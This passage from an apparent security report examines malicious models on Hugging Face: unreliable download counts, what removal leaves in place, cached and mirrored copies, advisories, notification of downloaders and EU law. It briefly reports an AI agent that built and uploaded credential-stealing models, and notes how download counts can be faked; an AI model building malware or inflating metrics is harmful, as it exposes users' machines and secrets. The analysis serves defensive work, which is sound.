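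One machine can add many downloads to a model's count. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the download function contacts the hub each time to check for a newer version, even when the file is already in the local cache, unless the user has turned on offline mode. If a company's test server runs a program 200 times a day, and each run loads the model and sends one request for config.json, the server adds 6,000 downloads in 30 days, although it fetched the weights only once.

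Hugging Face prevents some of this repetition for datasets by counting everything that one IP address downloads from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Its rule for counting model downloads has no equivalent.

The hub's own activity has also increased the count. In an older forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model they had never used showed about 11 downloads. According to the reply, the site's built-in feature for trying out a model loaded it in the background, which added to the count.

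The count can also be too low. If a repository has no counted file, or the user's software never requests it, the count stays at zero however many people download the weights. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher reported getting the counter to work by adding a dummy config.yaml. In *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, the uploader of two models with a config.json still saw zero until they removed a tag from the models' pages with Hugging Face's help.

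Download counts may understate how many people loaded a malicious model, because many malicious models are not real models and may lack the usual files. If an attacker uploaded a single pickle file, the page could show zero downloads even after several people had loaded it. A proxy repository can also hide users from the count, since it may fetch a model once and then pass it to hundreds of engineers.

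Even the all-time download count isn't stable. The June 2026 discussion began because the count for Qwen3.5-4B, a popular language model, had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. Hugging Face called this a known issue and said it was working on it.

### What the published figures mean

The table below gives the download figures from HiddenLayer, OODA Loop, ThreatRoundup and Ali and Case for several malicious uploads.

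| Upload | Downloads | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | About 244,000 | Under 18 hours |
| Fake 23andMe model | "Thousands" | Unknown |
| Two Mir2k models | 1,946 | Up to November 27, 2026 |
| Three timdedid models | 482 | Up to November 27, 2026 |
| antarge/minilm-finetuned | 126 | Within an hour of upload |
| LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model | 108 | Three days |

The download figure for privacy-filter is the largest and probably the least reliable. HiddenLayer considered both its downloads and its 667 likes "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but ten of the likes came from accounts with apparently generated names.

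Downloads are easier to fake than likes because they don't require an account. One computer could produce 244,000 downloads in about seven hours while staying within Hugging Face's limit for anonymous visitors, which is 3,000 requests every five minutes. It could do this with HEAD requests alone, without fetching any of the model. This assumes that Hugging Face doesn't filter out such traffic, but its description of how it counts downloads mentions no filter.

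Some real people presumably downloaded privacy-filter too, since it was at the top of the trending list, but the total doesn't show how many. It may also omit some of them, because the instructions told users to copy the repository and, according to a reply on the company's forum, copying with git counts only if it requests one of the files used for counting downloads.

TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* described the attack as distributing malware to "more than 240,000 computers". This description treats every request as a separate computer and doesn't account for people who downloaded the files but never ran them, or who ran them on macOS or Linux.

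Automated scanners could account for many of the 108 downloads of lqc_model, the March 2026 reverse shell, although an attacker would hardly bother to fake such a small number. JFrog has described a system that checks every new model on Hugging Face several times a day, and other security companies monitor the hub as well. The downloads of minilm-finetuned, a model that ran shell commands when loaded, also suggest automated scanning. It had 126 downloads within an hour of appearing, more than lqc_model had in three days, and that many people are unlikely to have found an obscure new upload so quickly.

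Scanners can also make the attacker's records of victims unreliable. Tools such as ModelShield load the models they test, so the first machines to connect to the attacker through a reverse shell may belong to researchers.

Swanson told Forbes that people had downloaded the fake 23andMe model thousands of times before anyone spotted it. This figure is harder to assess because nobody outside Protect AI can check it without a repository name, a time period or an exact number. It also counts downloads, so the number of people who downloaded the model may be smaller.

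The title of Düzgün's report describes 2,428 downloads as "2400+ Victims". The count included downloads of every GGUF file, so one person could have accounted for several. The uploader added Mir2k's harmful command only on November 26, the day before Düzgün published the figures, so at most two days' worth of the 1,946 Mir2k downloads could have included it. People who downloaded it earlier have a dangerous program on their disks and should delete it, but the model's output would not have included an instruction to start it.

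### Evidence of actual victims

Very little public evidence identifies anyone these models harmed. The closest evidence in JFrog's 2024 report is from the page for star23/baller8, one of the models related to goober2, where users complained that the model contained a dangerous payload. JFrog inferred that these users were victims. Hugging Face blocked the model after several reports.

JFrog may be right, but a user could have discovered the payload without running it, by seeing a scanner's warning or opening the file in a tool that lists its instructions. The complaints show that people found the model and probably downloaded it, but not that an attacker got into anyone's machine.

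JFrog's decoy machine provides better evidence of what happened after the payload ran. Its connection to the attacker stayed open for a day, and whoever controlled the other end could have run commands, but none arrived. In terms of the five steps, the attacker gained access but didn't use it. One decoy can't show what happened on other machines.

In a case from November 2026, researchers could look for stolen data directly. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes JFrog's investigation of a fake Llama model that an AI agent had built and uploaded. The payload collected passwords and keys and sent them to Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the machine that had made it, and the agent published its own API key and database password.

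JFrog found no sign that the payload had sent back data from a real victim. This is stronger evidence about whether anyone was compromised than a download count, because a successful theft should have left stolen data for JFrog to find. However, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories on the same day, so few people had time to load the models.

No company appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker entered its systems through a malicious model it had downloaded from Hugging Face. Hugging Face itself is the only organization found to have confirmed a compromise through a malicious upload of any kind. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing servers in July, and that the attacker then stole credentials and entered several internal systems.

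The lack of other confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none occurred. A company whose AWS password is stolen may not notice until it gets an unexpected bill, weeks after an engineer tried a model and deleted it. Even if investigators trace the theft to that model, they may have no duty to publish the finding.

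## What removal stops and what it leaves in place

*Removal* means the hub deletes or disables a repository, so nobody can download it from there. Dealing with existing copies would take a *recall*, in which the publisher gets the copies back or has them destroyed, or a *revocation*, which makes them stop working.

Hugging Face can remove a model, but it can't recall or revoke copies that people have already downloaded. A recall would require a list of who has the copies, which the hub doesn't have for anonymous downloads. Revocation would require software on the user's machine that checks whether a copy is still allowed and refuses to open it if not. Phones can do this with some apps, but the usual programs for loading models don't.

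Hugging Face's Content Policy bans malicious code and lists what staff may do about a violation. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the list in *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. Staff can ask the uploader to change the content, lower its ranking, add an adult-content tag, remove or disable access, restrict interactions, or close the account. The list is open-ended, but every item concerns the repository or the uploader, not copies that other people already have. The policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* recorded no change to it up to October 2026.

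### What people see after a removal

Accounts of a removal often don't distinguish between deleting a repository and disabling it. HiddenLayer used both "removed" and "disabled" for the fake OpenAI model, while The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled access. The difference matters to investigators because a disabled repository still has a page on the site.

A program that requests a file from a disabled repository gets error 403 and the text "Access to this resource is disabled." If the repository no longer exists, the program gets "Repository Not Found", which also appears for a misspelled name or a private model. Neither message gives a reason. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.errors* describes the first error as meaning that the repository's author disabled it, so an engineer who looked it up could easily conclude that the owner had withdrawn an ordinary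 model. The library still distinguished the two errors in version 1.2.2, according to Hugging Face's *test_utils_errors.py*.

Someone who opens the page in a browser learns slightly more. On PoisonGPT's page, *Access to this model has been disabled*, Hugging Face explains that the repository broke the site's terms and content guidelines. The page still shows the uploader's model card, with its warning that some prompts produce false answers. In 2026, Hugging Face gave an even vaguer reason for disabling another model: "This content infringes our Content Policy". A visitor couldn't tell from either notice whether the files might have harmed their machine.

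Removing a model seems to remove its file list too. Hugging Face disabled one model after an intellectual property complaint from Stability AI, an image-generation company, and the model's files tab is still online but shows only a notice. An investigator who arrives after a removal therefore can't get file names or hashes from the page, and has to hope that whoever found the model published them.

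User comments can last longer. Hugging Face's page for another disabled model, *azharmobinok/image2text*, still has a Community tab with six discussions. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on 4chan forum posts, but *Decision to Post*, a discussion KCramer started about it, was still readable in September 2025. Comments may be useful evidence because, as Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains, reporting a repository also opens a public discussion. But that page doesn't cover what stays online after a removal, so investigators can't count on finding comments.

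Under European law, the person who uploaded a removed model gets a better explanation than the people who downloaded it. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires a company that removes content to send the affected user a statement of reasons, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. That user is the person who posted the content, who in these cases may be the attacker.

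### Why cached copies still load

Since Hugging Face's library normally checks the hub for a newer version before loading a model, one might expect a program to fail once the hub has removed its model. It usually won't if the files are in the local cache. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, from a version before 1.0, has the following steps:

1. The library requests the file's details from the hub.
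2. The hub returns an error because the repository is disabled or missing.
3. The library looks up which revision it last downloaded under that name.
4. If it finds the file, it passes the cached copy to the program without a warning.

If the user chose a download folder instead of the cache, the library logs a warning that it couldn't reach the hub and is using the existing file.

This design is sensible for outages, since a fault at Hugging Face would otherwise stop programs worldwide. But this code treats a disabled repository the same as an outage, even though the library can distinguish between them.

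Hugging Face could interrupt more programs by deleting only the malicious file than by disabling the whole repository. If the repository still exists but the requested file is gone, the library stops with an error instead of falling back on the cache. However, the rest of the attacker's repository would stay online.

Neither kind of removal affects a program that specifies a full commit hash and already has the file from that revision in its cache, because the library returns the cached file without contacting the hub. Fixing the revision is a good precaution against an owner who changes a model later, but it also prevents the program from detecting a removal.

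A machine with no copy of the model will fail to load it, and the error can be confusing. After Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan, a user in KCramer's discussion thread got a message suggesting that they check their internet connection, and asked whether this was intentional.

### Copies on other servers

A proxy repository can hide the removal from a company's staff. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* explains how to change one setting so that the library sends its requests to the company's own server instead of the hub. If that server stored a malicious model before Hugging Face removed it, new machines could still download the model months later, until an administrator deletes the stored copy.

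Container images that include the weights also keep working. An image that downloads the weights at startup will fail on any server without a cached copy, which gives somebody a reason to investigate.

Other people may also have put copies online. In the GPT-4chan discussion, a user called Aspie96 linked to the model's smaller files on GitHub and its weights on the Internet Archive. Later, after Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, announced a ban on models of real people, users organized a larger effort on Discord, a chat service, to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes the result.

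Those users wanted the models, but few people would want to preserve a password stealer. The attacker is more likely than anyone else to upload malicious code again, as may have happened when JFrog found goober2's payload in other repositories. People are more likely to spread altered weights without knowing it. PoisonGPT, for example, works as an ordinary language model on most subjects. Its makers also kept a second copy online.

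### Malicious packages on mirrors

Malicious software packages can survive removal from a registry on *mirrors*, which are servers that copy the whole registry so that users can download from somewhere closer. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found many malicious packages on mirrors of PyPI, the Python registry, especially in China. Mirrors copy new packages at regular intervals, but some mirroring software, such as Bandersnatch, may not copy deletions.

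Two later studies counted the malicious packages on PyPI mirrors. *IntelliRadar* (2024) found 781 on Tsinghua University's mirror, 168 on Tencent's and one on Alibaba's, and noted that PyPI doesn't formally notify mirrors when it removes a package. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 across the major mirrors, including over 1,000 each on Tsinghua's and Tencent's but only a few on Alibaba's.

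Both groups of researchers alerted the mirrors' operators, and Tsinghua and Tencent deleted the packages after the second warning. The higher count may partly reflect a better detection tool, but the first warning evidently didn't keep malicious packages off the mirrors. Alibaba's mirror had low numbers, which suggests that a mirror can largely avoid the problem.

Other registries besides PyPI are affected. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) used 23 mirrors of npm, PyPI and RubyGems, Ruby's registry, to recover malicious packages after their removal. For the Go language, *Beyond Takedown* (2026) compared malicious packages' GitHub repositories with the copies on Go's public proxy server. Of 390 repositories the researchers could follow from June to July, 74 were already gone from GitHub in June. The study concluded that the proxy often keeps serving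 such packages long after their source disappears.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for models. Copying an entire package registry is practical, but a full copy of a hub with over two million models would be enormous, so a model mirror is more likely to fetch files only when someone requests them. It would then miss most obscure uploads that lasted only a few days. Software packages also install other packages automatically, which gives old copies more chances to spread.

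A mirror that copies additions but not deletions will keep a malicious model just as it would keep a malicious package. Some model mirrors are large, such as Ant Group's, which has more than 705,000 models. Nobody seems to have published a count of removed models that are still on mirrors.

### How long the models stayed online

The time a malicious model spends on the hub is the time before anyone discovers it plus the time Hugging Face takes to act on the report.

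| Upload | Before discovery | From report to removal |
|---|---|---|
| ReversingLabs' two models (2025) | Unknown | Under 24 hours |
| LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model | 3 days | Within 2 days |
| Six anthfu repositories | Up to 13 days | Unknown |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | Probably under 18 hours | About a day at most |
| 13 repositories from an AI agent | Under a day | Under a day |

ReversingLabs reported the two models it had found on January 20, 2025. The anthfu account uploaded its six repositories on April 24, 2026, and HiddenLayer exposed them on May 7. HiddenLayer found them through the much more conspicuous privacy-filter attack, because some of the suspected fake accounts that had liked that repository also followed anthfu. Without that link, the six might have stayed up much longer.

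People probably made more copies of most of these models before discovery than in the time Hugging Face then took to remove them. The reverse-shell model lqc_model had 108 downloads in its first three days, or 36 a day. Hugging Face took at most two days to remove it, which would have added up to 72 downloads at that rate. If Hugging Face also took two days to remove the anthfu repositories, that was only about 13 percent of the time they were online.

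A late discovery also gives the uploader time to change the files. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the uploader of lqc_model saved 12 revisions on March 27 and 28, apparently while adjusting the payload.

A fast response matters more when a model is popular. Even if most of privacy-filter's 244,000 recorded downloads were fake, it could have attracted more real users in one hour at the top of the trending list than lqc_model did in three days.

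All these times come from models that somebody found, so they are weak evidence about models nobody has noticed. *CHASE* (2026) describes a PyPI package, downloaded 37,100 times, that stole AWS passwords from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024.

Downloads can also continue after a removal. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* defines the "residual period" of a malicious package as the time from its discovery to its last download. For a model on a mirror, that period could continue for years after Hugging Face removes the original.

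### Marking withdrawn models

When some software registries withdraw a package, they leave a mark that other programs can read. PyPI can quarantine a suspicious project, which prevents new installations while its administrators investigate. PEP 792, a Python standard from 2025, defines a `quarantined` status for this, which can include a written reason. The status may be temporary, because administrators can later clear or delete the project. The JavaScript registry npm often leaves a more lasting mark by replacing a malicious package with an empty placeholder under the same name.

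Hugging Face already has part of such a system. Its *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api* includes a `disabled` field that programs can request. A company could check every model it holds against the hub by name each night and list the disabled ones. But it would have to find out why each was disabled, because Hugging Face disables repositories over copyright complaints and missing content as well as malware. The check also couldn't distinguish deleted repositories from private ones.

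A specific mark for malware would make that list much more useful. It would work for people who downloaded anonymously, since the hub wouldn't need to identify them, and mirrors could use it to delete their own copies. Hugging Face's library could also check for the mark before loading a cached model and refuse to load marked ones, which would be close to revocation.

Refusing to load them would be risky, however, because a mistaken mark could shut down working systems at many companies at once. Scanners can produce many false alarms. In a test by Ali and Case, one wrongly flagged 91 of 252 harmless files. An attacker might also try to get a competitor's model marked. Hugging Face would need people to confirm each case and a quick way to reverse mistakes.

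Marking a repository's name as malicious would also flag harmless early revisions along with a malicious later one, and it would miss a copy that someone had renamed or uploaded from another account. Programs that work offline or specify a commit hash wouldn't detect the mark unless someone ran a separate check.

These are good reasons for the library to show a warning instead of blocking the model, and for Hugging Face to mark individual revisions where it can. They are weaker reasons for no mark at all, since a mistaken warning would waste perhaps an hour of an engineer's time, while the current code can load a known malicious file from the cache without warning.

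## Who was warned about the removed models

People who already have a malicious model when Hugging Face removes it depend on someone to warn them. An *advisory* is a public warning that names a malicious model and explains what to do about it. A *direct notice* is a message to a person or organization that the sender knows downloaded the model.

An advisory helps only people who see it and realize it concerns them. An engineer who tried five small language models in March and kept one is unlikely to realize that an article in April is about one of the other four. A direct notice would remind the engineer, but the sender needs a record of who downloaded the model and a way to contact them.

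Security companies and independent researchers published warnings about all the best-known cases. No one who downloaded the models is known to have been notified directly.

### The public warnings

The table below includes the fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency. Antipov reports that Pluto Security traced these models to 31 repositories under seven accounts, in a campaign that began in September 2026.

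| Case | Who published the warning | Timing | Steps for people with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT (2023) | Huynh and Hardouin, its makers | Before removal | None found |
| goober2 (2024) | JFrog | After removal | None found |
| Fake 23andMe model (2024) | Protect AI, through Forbes | After removal | None found |
| Two reverse-shell models (2025) | ReversingLabs | Probably at least 11 days after removal | None, but it listed hashes |
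| lqc_model (March 2026) | The researchers who found it | Around the time of removal | Yes |
| privacy-filter (May 2026) | HiddenLayer | Before removal, with an update afterwards | Yes |
| Fake Qwen2 models (October 2026) | Pluto Security | After the main removal, with one copy still online | Yes |
| 13 repositories from an AI agent (November 2026) | JFrog | Same day as removal | Yes |
| Five GGUF models (November 2026) | Düzgün | A day or two before removal | Yes |

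All the 2026 warnings included advice for people who had a copy. The earlier ones apparently didn't, and mainly described new kinds of attack. ReversingLabs explained at length why a broken pickle can still run code, and ended by inviting readers who needed pickle to contact the company. It listed hashes that a security team could have searched for, but didn't tell engineers who had loaded one of the models whether to wipe their machines.

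ReversingLabs also seems to have waited before publishing its findings. It reported the models on January 20, 2025, but CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of software attacks, dates their discovery to February. The models must have been discovered before they were reported, so February is probably when ReversingLabs published. Anyone who had loaded the models would have had no public reason to check until then.

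The Forbes report on the fake 23andMe model doesn't really count as an advisory, because it apparently didn't give the repository's name.

PoisonGPT's makers wanted publicity, so their warning came early. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported that the model had more than 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh told Vice, without giving evidence, that the people who downloaded it probably knew about the false fact and wanted to study its effect. Vice also reported that the model's page called it a research model without revealing that it gave false answers. The card on the disabled page does have such a warning, so either Vice overlooked it or someone added it later, in which case the first people to download the model may not have known what was wrong with it.

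### How useful the advice was

The researchers who found lqc_model, the March 2026 reverse shell, wrote an advisory for people who had downloaded it before its removal. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* tells anyone who loaded the model to treat the machine as compromised and replace the passwords and keys on it. It also suggests checking for active connections to the attacker's server, but this check could mislead people who read the advisory late, because an attacker who stole the passwords in March and then disconnected would leave no active connection in April. The researchers published the advisory on a personal page hosted by GitHub, where few of the people who needed it are likely to have seen it.

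On the afternoon of May 7, while the privacy-filter repository was still online, HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the repository's files on Windows to disconnect the machine from sensitive networks, replace its passwords and run a full antivirus scan. By the next morning, HiddenLayer had updated its advice, telling them to wipe the machine instead of trying to clean it, and not to log in to anything from it before wiping it. It had also added the six anthfu repositories to the warning.

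Someone who read only the first version of the advisory might have run a scan, found nothing and kept using the machine. Corrections to an advisory don't automatically reach its earlier readers, but the sender of a direct notice can write to the same people again.

News coverage can help an advisory reach more people. heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* repeated the warning about privacy-filter for readers of the German technology site and directed them to HiddenLayer for the list of files. The 240,000 downloads, many of them fake, probably helped the story get this attention. Victims of a model with 108 downloads need a warning just as much, but such a model is less newsworthy.

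An earlier advisory about the fake Qwen2 models might have prevented some infections. Hugging Face and ModelScope, the Chinese hub, deleted the accounts behind the first wave after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared a few days later. Antipov mentions no public warning between the two waves. A warning could have alerted the attacker's targets, people who run models on servers with graphics processors, to watch for more tiny "test" versions of Qwen2. By October 28 the most popular fake, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads.

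This case is also some of the best evidence that a malicious model on the hub had real victims. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later. An administrator may have noticed and intervened, but would also have needed to know that some versions opened a reverse shell. Antipov relays advice to check the whole server and replace its passwords, since deleting the miner may leave a backdoor in place.

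### Warnings before a removal

Publishing a warning before the hub removes a model warns users sooner, but it also tells curious people where to find the model. Düzgün published the report on the five GGUF models on November 27, 2026, while all five were still online and together had 2,428 downloads. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, put the total at 2,807 the next day, after Hugging Face had disabled them. Some of the 379 extra downloads probably came from researchers who had read the report and wanted samples, and others may have come from people who hadn't heard about it.

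Düzgün advised people with a copy to search their machines for signs of the malware and to scan their GGUF files with a free tool, gguf-radar. The advice was useful because, according to Düzgün, antivirus programs did not detect the compressed version of the program hidden in one of the models.

The warning also had to reach people who had never used Hugging Face, whom Hugging Face could not have notified even with perfect records of its own downloads. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the timdedid models on Ollama, a service with its own public library of models to run at home. Cornelißen identified the model without downloading it, by matching a hash in Ollama's public list of the model's files to the one in Düzgün's report. On November 29 the model was still available on Ollama, with 173 downloads.

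### What Hugging Face told its users

No Hugging Face advisory has been found for any of these nine cases. The company's comments on them were short, and most were published by others. Brigitte Tousignant, its head of communications, told Vice that PoisonGPT broke the rule against "intentionally deceptive content". Its security team confirmed to HiddenLayer that privacy-filter had violated the terms of service. These comments explain why the models were removed, but not what the files could have done to a user's machine, which anyone with a copy needs to know.

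Hugging Face has been much more open about attacks on its own systems. On July 16, 2026, it published a statement about the intrusion that had begun with a malicious dataset. The company explained how the attacker got in, what it had repaired and what it didn't yet know. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and to review recent activity on their accounts, and it promised to contact affected partners and customers directly "as required". ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) repeated the advice about tokens five days later for readers in Thailand.

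But even this statement didn't name the malicious dataset or list any signs of the attack that other companies could search for. If the dataset was public, anyone else who had downloaded it couldn't tell from the statement whether they had a copy. One reader asked in the comments for a feed to notify users of future security incidents.

Hugging Face has identified and emailed affected users before. In May 2024, it suspected that an intruder had accessed passwords and tokens stored in Spaces, its service for hosting model demonstrations. Bitdefender quotes the company's statement that users whose tokens it had revoked "already received an email notice". SC Magazine's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reports that those emails went out before the public announcement.

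Hugging Face could also have privately notified people who downloaded a malicious model, so the lack of a public record doesn't prove that it sent no notices. A notice about lqc_model might have gone to only a handful of accounts, since scanners probably made many of the model's 108 downloads. The recipients would have had little reason to publish it, particularly if they worked for a company that didn't want to discuss a possible break-in. Hugging Face may also contact large customers privately under their contracts, and a recipient may have posted about a notice in a forum thread that went unnoticed.

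The lack of public reports of a warning is stronger evidence that none was sent in the bigger cases. If Hugging Face had emailed even a few hundred people about privacy-filter or qwen2-tiny, someone would probably have posted the message, and reporters covering the story would have had a reason to mention it. Hugging Face probably sent no mass notice in those cases, but it's much harder to tell whether it contacted a few people.

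### Whether direct notice was possible

Hugging Face sells some publishers a log with one line for each download-related request to their repositories. According to Hugging Face, each line includes the time, the repository, the type of request, the country and the software that made the request. It also includes a hash of the person's user ID if they were logged in, or of their IP address if they weren't. Hugging Face calls these hashes "non-reversible", so a publisher can count the different people who downloaded a model without learning who they were.

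Hugging Face can email its account holders, and it seems to know, at least briefly, which account made each logged-in request, because it needs the user ID in order to hash it. This is an inference from the publishers' logs. Hugging Face's description of those logs doesn't cover the records the company keeps for its own use.

Even if Hugging Face stored only the hashes, it could probably still identify the accounts by hashing every user ID on the site and looking for matches. This would fail only if it had mixed a secret value into the hashes and then destroyed the secret. The same method could recover many IP addresses, because IPv4, the older and still common type, has only about 4.3 billion possible values. But an IP address alone wouldn't give Hugging Face an email address to send a warning to.

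However, Hugging Face may not keep such detailed records for malicious repositories. The publishers' logs require a special data pipeline, and the company offers them only as an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan, which an attacker is unlikely to have bought. Hugging Face may keep its ordinary server logs for only a few weeks. That would be long enough to cover the 13 repositories from the AI agent, which were online for less than a day, but perhaps not a model that nobody noticed for a year.

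If the records exist, Hugging Face could use them to make a better list of people to warn than one would expect from the download count. It could use the type of request to leave out people whose software had only checked a file's details, and it could send a single message to an account that had made 6,000 requests.

The list would still leave out people who weren't logged in, and anyone who got the model from a mirror, a colleague or a container image. If a company's proxy repository had fetched the model, the notice would go to the account whose token the proxy used, and it's possible that nobody reads that account's email. But one engineer who gets the notice can pass it to the security team, which can then look for other copies, so the hub doesn't need to reach every user at a company.

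Another company may sometimes know more than Hugging Face about who was affected. Amazon's cloud service hosted the server that lqc_model connected to, so Amazon may have had records of the machines that contacted that server. Those records would identify machines that ran the payload, while Hugging Face could only have identified accounts that fetched the file. There is no public sign that Amazon contacted the machines' owners.

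### Automatic warnings

Programs can also warn users. When a JavaScript developer installs packages from npm, the npm program normally sends the registry a list of the project's packages and their versions. The registry compares the list with a database of known problems, including malware, and the program prints any matches. The developer can repeat the check by running `npm audit`.

Like a malware mark on the hub, this check works for anonymous users and for developers who don't follow security news. It also works for a package that someone installed months before anyone knew it was malicious, as long as the package is still in the project and someone runs the check.

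Several public databases supply this sort of information:

- **CVE** gives numbers to security flaws in products. Something that was malicious from the start generally doesn't get one, although a backdoor that an attacker adds to a genuine program can.
- **OSV** describes vulnerable packages in a standard format, so that a program can compare them with the versions in a project.
- **The OpenSSF malicious-packages list**, from the Open Source Security Foundation, uses the OSV format to report packages that are themselves malware.
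- **GitHub's malware advisories** mostly concern npm, which GitHub owns. They are the ones that appear in an npm audit.

OSV, the OpenSSF list and GitHub's advisories are organized by software registry, such as npm or PyPI, and none appears to include Hugging Face. A malicious Python package can therefore get an entry that security tools check automatically, but a malicious model with the same payload is reported in a blog post instead.

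CVE numbers do exist for flaws in Hugging Face's own software. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three such flaws in Diffusers, a library for models that generate images. They let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. A company that follows CVEs would learn that it needed to update Diffusers, but not which repositories to look for. ThreatRoundup listed no CVE for the 13 repositories from the AI agent, and suggested that companies search their stored models with JFrog's two rules instead.

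Even a CVE doesn't guarantee that the maker of the software will warn anyone. On August 4, 2026, CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of security flaws, notified Hugging Face about a flaw in Transformers, the company's main library for running models. When CERT/CC published *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) four weeks later, it had received no statement from the company and knew of no fix. Transformers asks users before it runs a repository's own Python files, but in one situation it saved a file to the user's disk before asking. If that file was malicious, someone who refused would still have a copy, and probably wouldn't think they had downloaded anything.

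Extending these databases to models would require listing each model's harmful revisions as well as its name, and adding a check to the programs that load models. Neither seems very difficult compared with finding the malicious models.

### What European law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law from 2024, covers the security of products with digital elements, including software. Under Article 14, which applies from September 11, 2026, a manufacturer must inform affected users, and all users where appropriate, when it learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product or learns of a severe incident that affects the product's security. Where necessary, it must also explain what users can do to protect themselves.

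This comes close to requiring direct notices, but the duty falls on the manufacturer, which for a malicious model would be the attacker. The Act may not cover the model, since it generally excludes free uploads by people with no business purpose, and it's debatable whether a file of weights counts as software.

The Act's introduction also says that hosting products on an open repository does not by itself place them on the market. A hosting platform counts as a distributor only if it supplies the software as part of a commercial activity. Hugging Face is a business, so some of its paid services might arguably meet that condition, but its free hosting of other people's models looks like what the exception was meant for. Even if it were a distributor, its main duty on learning of a vulnerability would be to tell the manufacturer and, if the risk was significant, the authorities.

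The Act could help the customers of a company that builds a malicious model into a product it sells. The company is itself a manufacturer and must inform its customers if the model causes a severe incident. It can do this only after discovering the problem, so its customers also depend on somebody warning the company.

The Digital Services Act applies more directly to hosting. A host must give the uploader its reasons for a removal. Under Article 16, it must also tell anyone who reported the content what it decided, if it has their contact details. Neither duty covers people who downloaded the content.

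Article 32 of the same law does protect people who have already received something harmful, but only if they bought it through an online marketplace. If a marketplace learns that a trader has sold an illegal product to consumers in the EU, it must inform everyone who bought it there in the previous six months and whose contact details it has. If it doesn't have everyone's details, it must publish the information on its site. Someone who downloads a free model hasn't bought anything from a trader, so this rule almost certainly doesn't cover malicious models on Hugging Face.

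Breaches of the hub itself are different because EU data protection law requires a company to tell people directly if a breach of their personal data is likely to put them at high risk. This may partly explain why Hugging Face promised to contact people affected by the July 2026 intrusion.

### Whether hubs should have to warn people

The best argument that the hub has a duty to warn people who downloaded a malicious model is that nobody else can warn them directly. The researchers who discover the model can only publish an advisory and hope that those people read it. The hub may be able to identify many of them, and it has already decided that the model was dangerous enough to remove.

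The number of notices would probably be manageable. In their 2026 scans, Ali and Case found about one malicious model a day on Hugging Face, and many of those were harmless tests. Everyone who had downloaded a particular model could get the same notice, and the researchers who reported the model would often have written most of it already.

Privacy is the most serious objection, because a hub can contact past downloaders only if it records who downloaded what. Those records could reveal what a company is working on, or that a particular person had downloaded an "uncensored" model like the two from Mir2k. Intruders could also steal them, and the July 2026 attacker got into several of Hugging Face's internal systems. Deleting the records after a short time would reduce this risk, but the hub could not then notify people whose records were deleted before the model was found to be malicious.

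False alarms are a strong argument against sending a notice whenever a scanner flags a model. If the hub had emailed people about every positive in Ali and Case's test of four scanners, nearly 99 percent of its warnings would have been wrong, and users would soon have stopped reading them. User reports aren't reliable enough either. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user reported a 44-byte file that turned out to be a researcher's harmless demonstration of a software bug. The user apologized and admitted not checking the explanation that came with it.

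These examples are much weaker arguments against sending notices once the hub has confirmed that a model is malicious and removed it. The hub would still sometimes be wrong, but in those cases it would already have taken down someone's work because of the same mistake.

Attackers could imitate the notices, for example by sending emails that urge people to install a fake cleaning tool. Hugging Face could reduce this risk by showing the same warning on the user's account page and never attaching files. Some people who downloaded the model without logging in might also assume they were safe because they hadn't received a notice.

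The marketplace rule in the Digital Services Act suggests a reasonable compromise. A hub would contact the people it could identify from existing records and publish an advisory for everyone else, without having to require logins or keep download histories for years. The advisory would be easier to introduce because it raises none of the privacy problems. It would also reach anonymous downloaders if they or their security tools checked it.

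## Matching a warning to a file and to models made from it

To act on an advisory, a company has to decide whether any file it holds is the model in the warning. This is easy if an engineer downloaded the model last week and remembers its name, but much harder if the file is called `pytorch_model.bin`, like many harmless ones, and someone copied it to a shared folder from a former colleague's laptop.

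"The same model" can mean a model from the same repository, from the same saved state of that repository, or with exactly the same contents. Each meaning has its own identifier.

| Identifier | What a match shows | What prevents a match |
|---|---|---|
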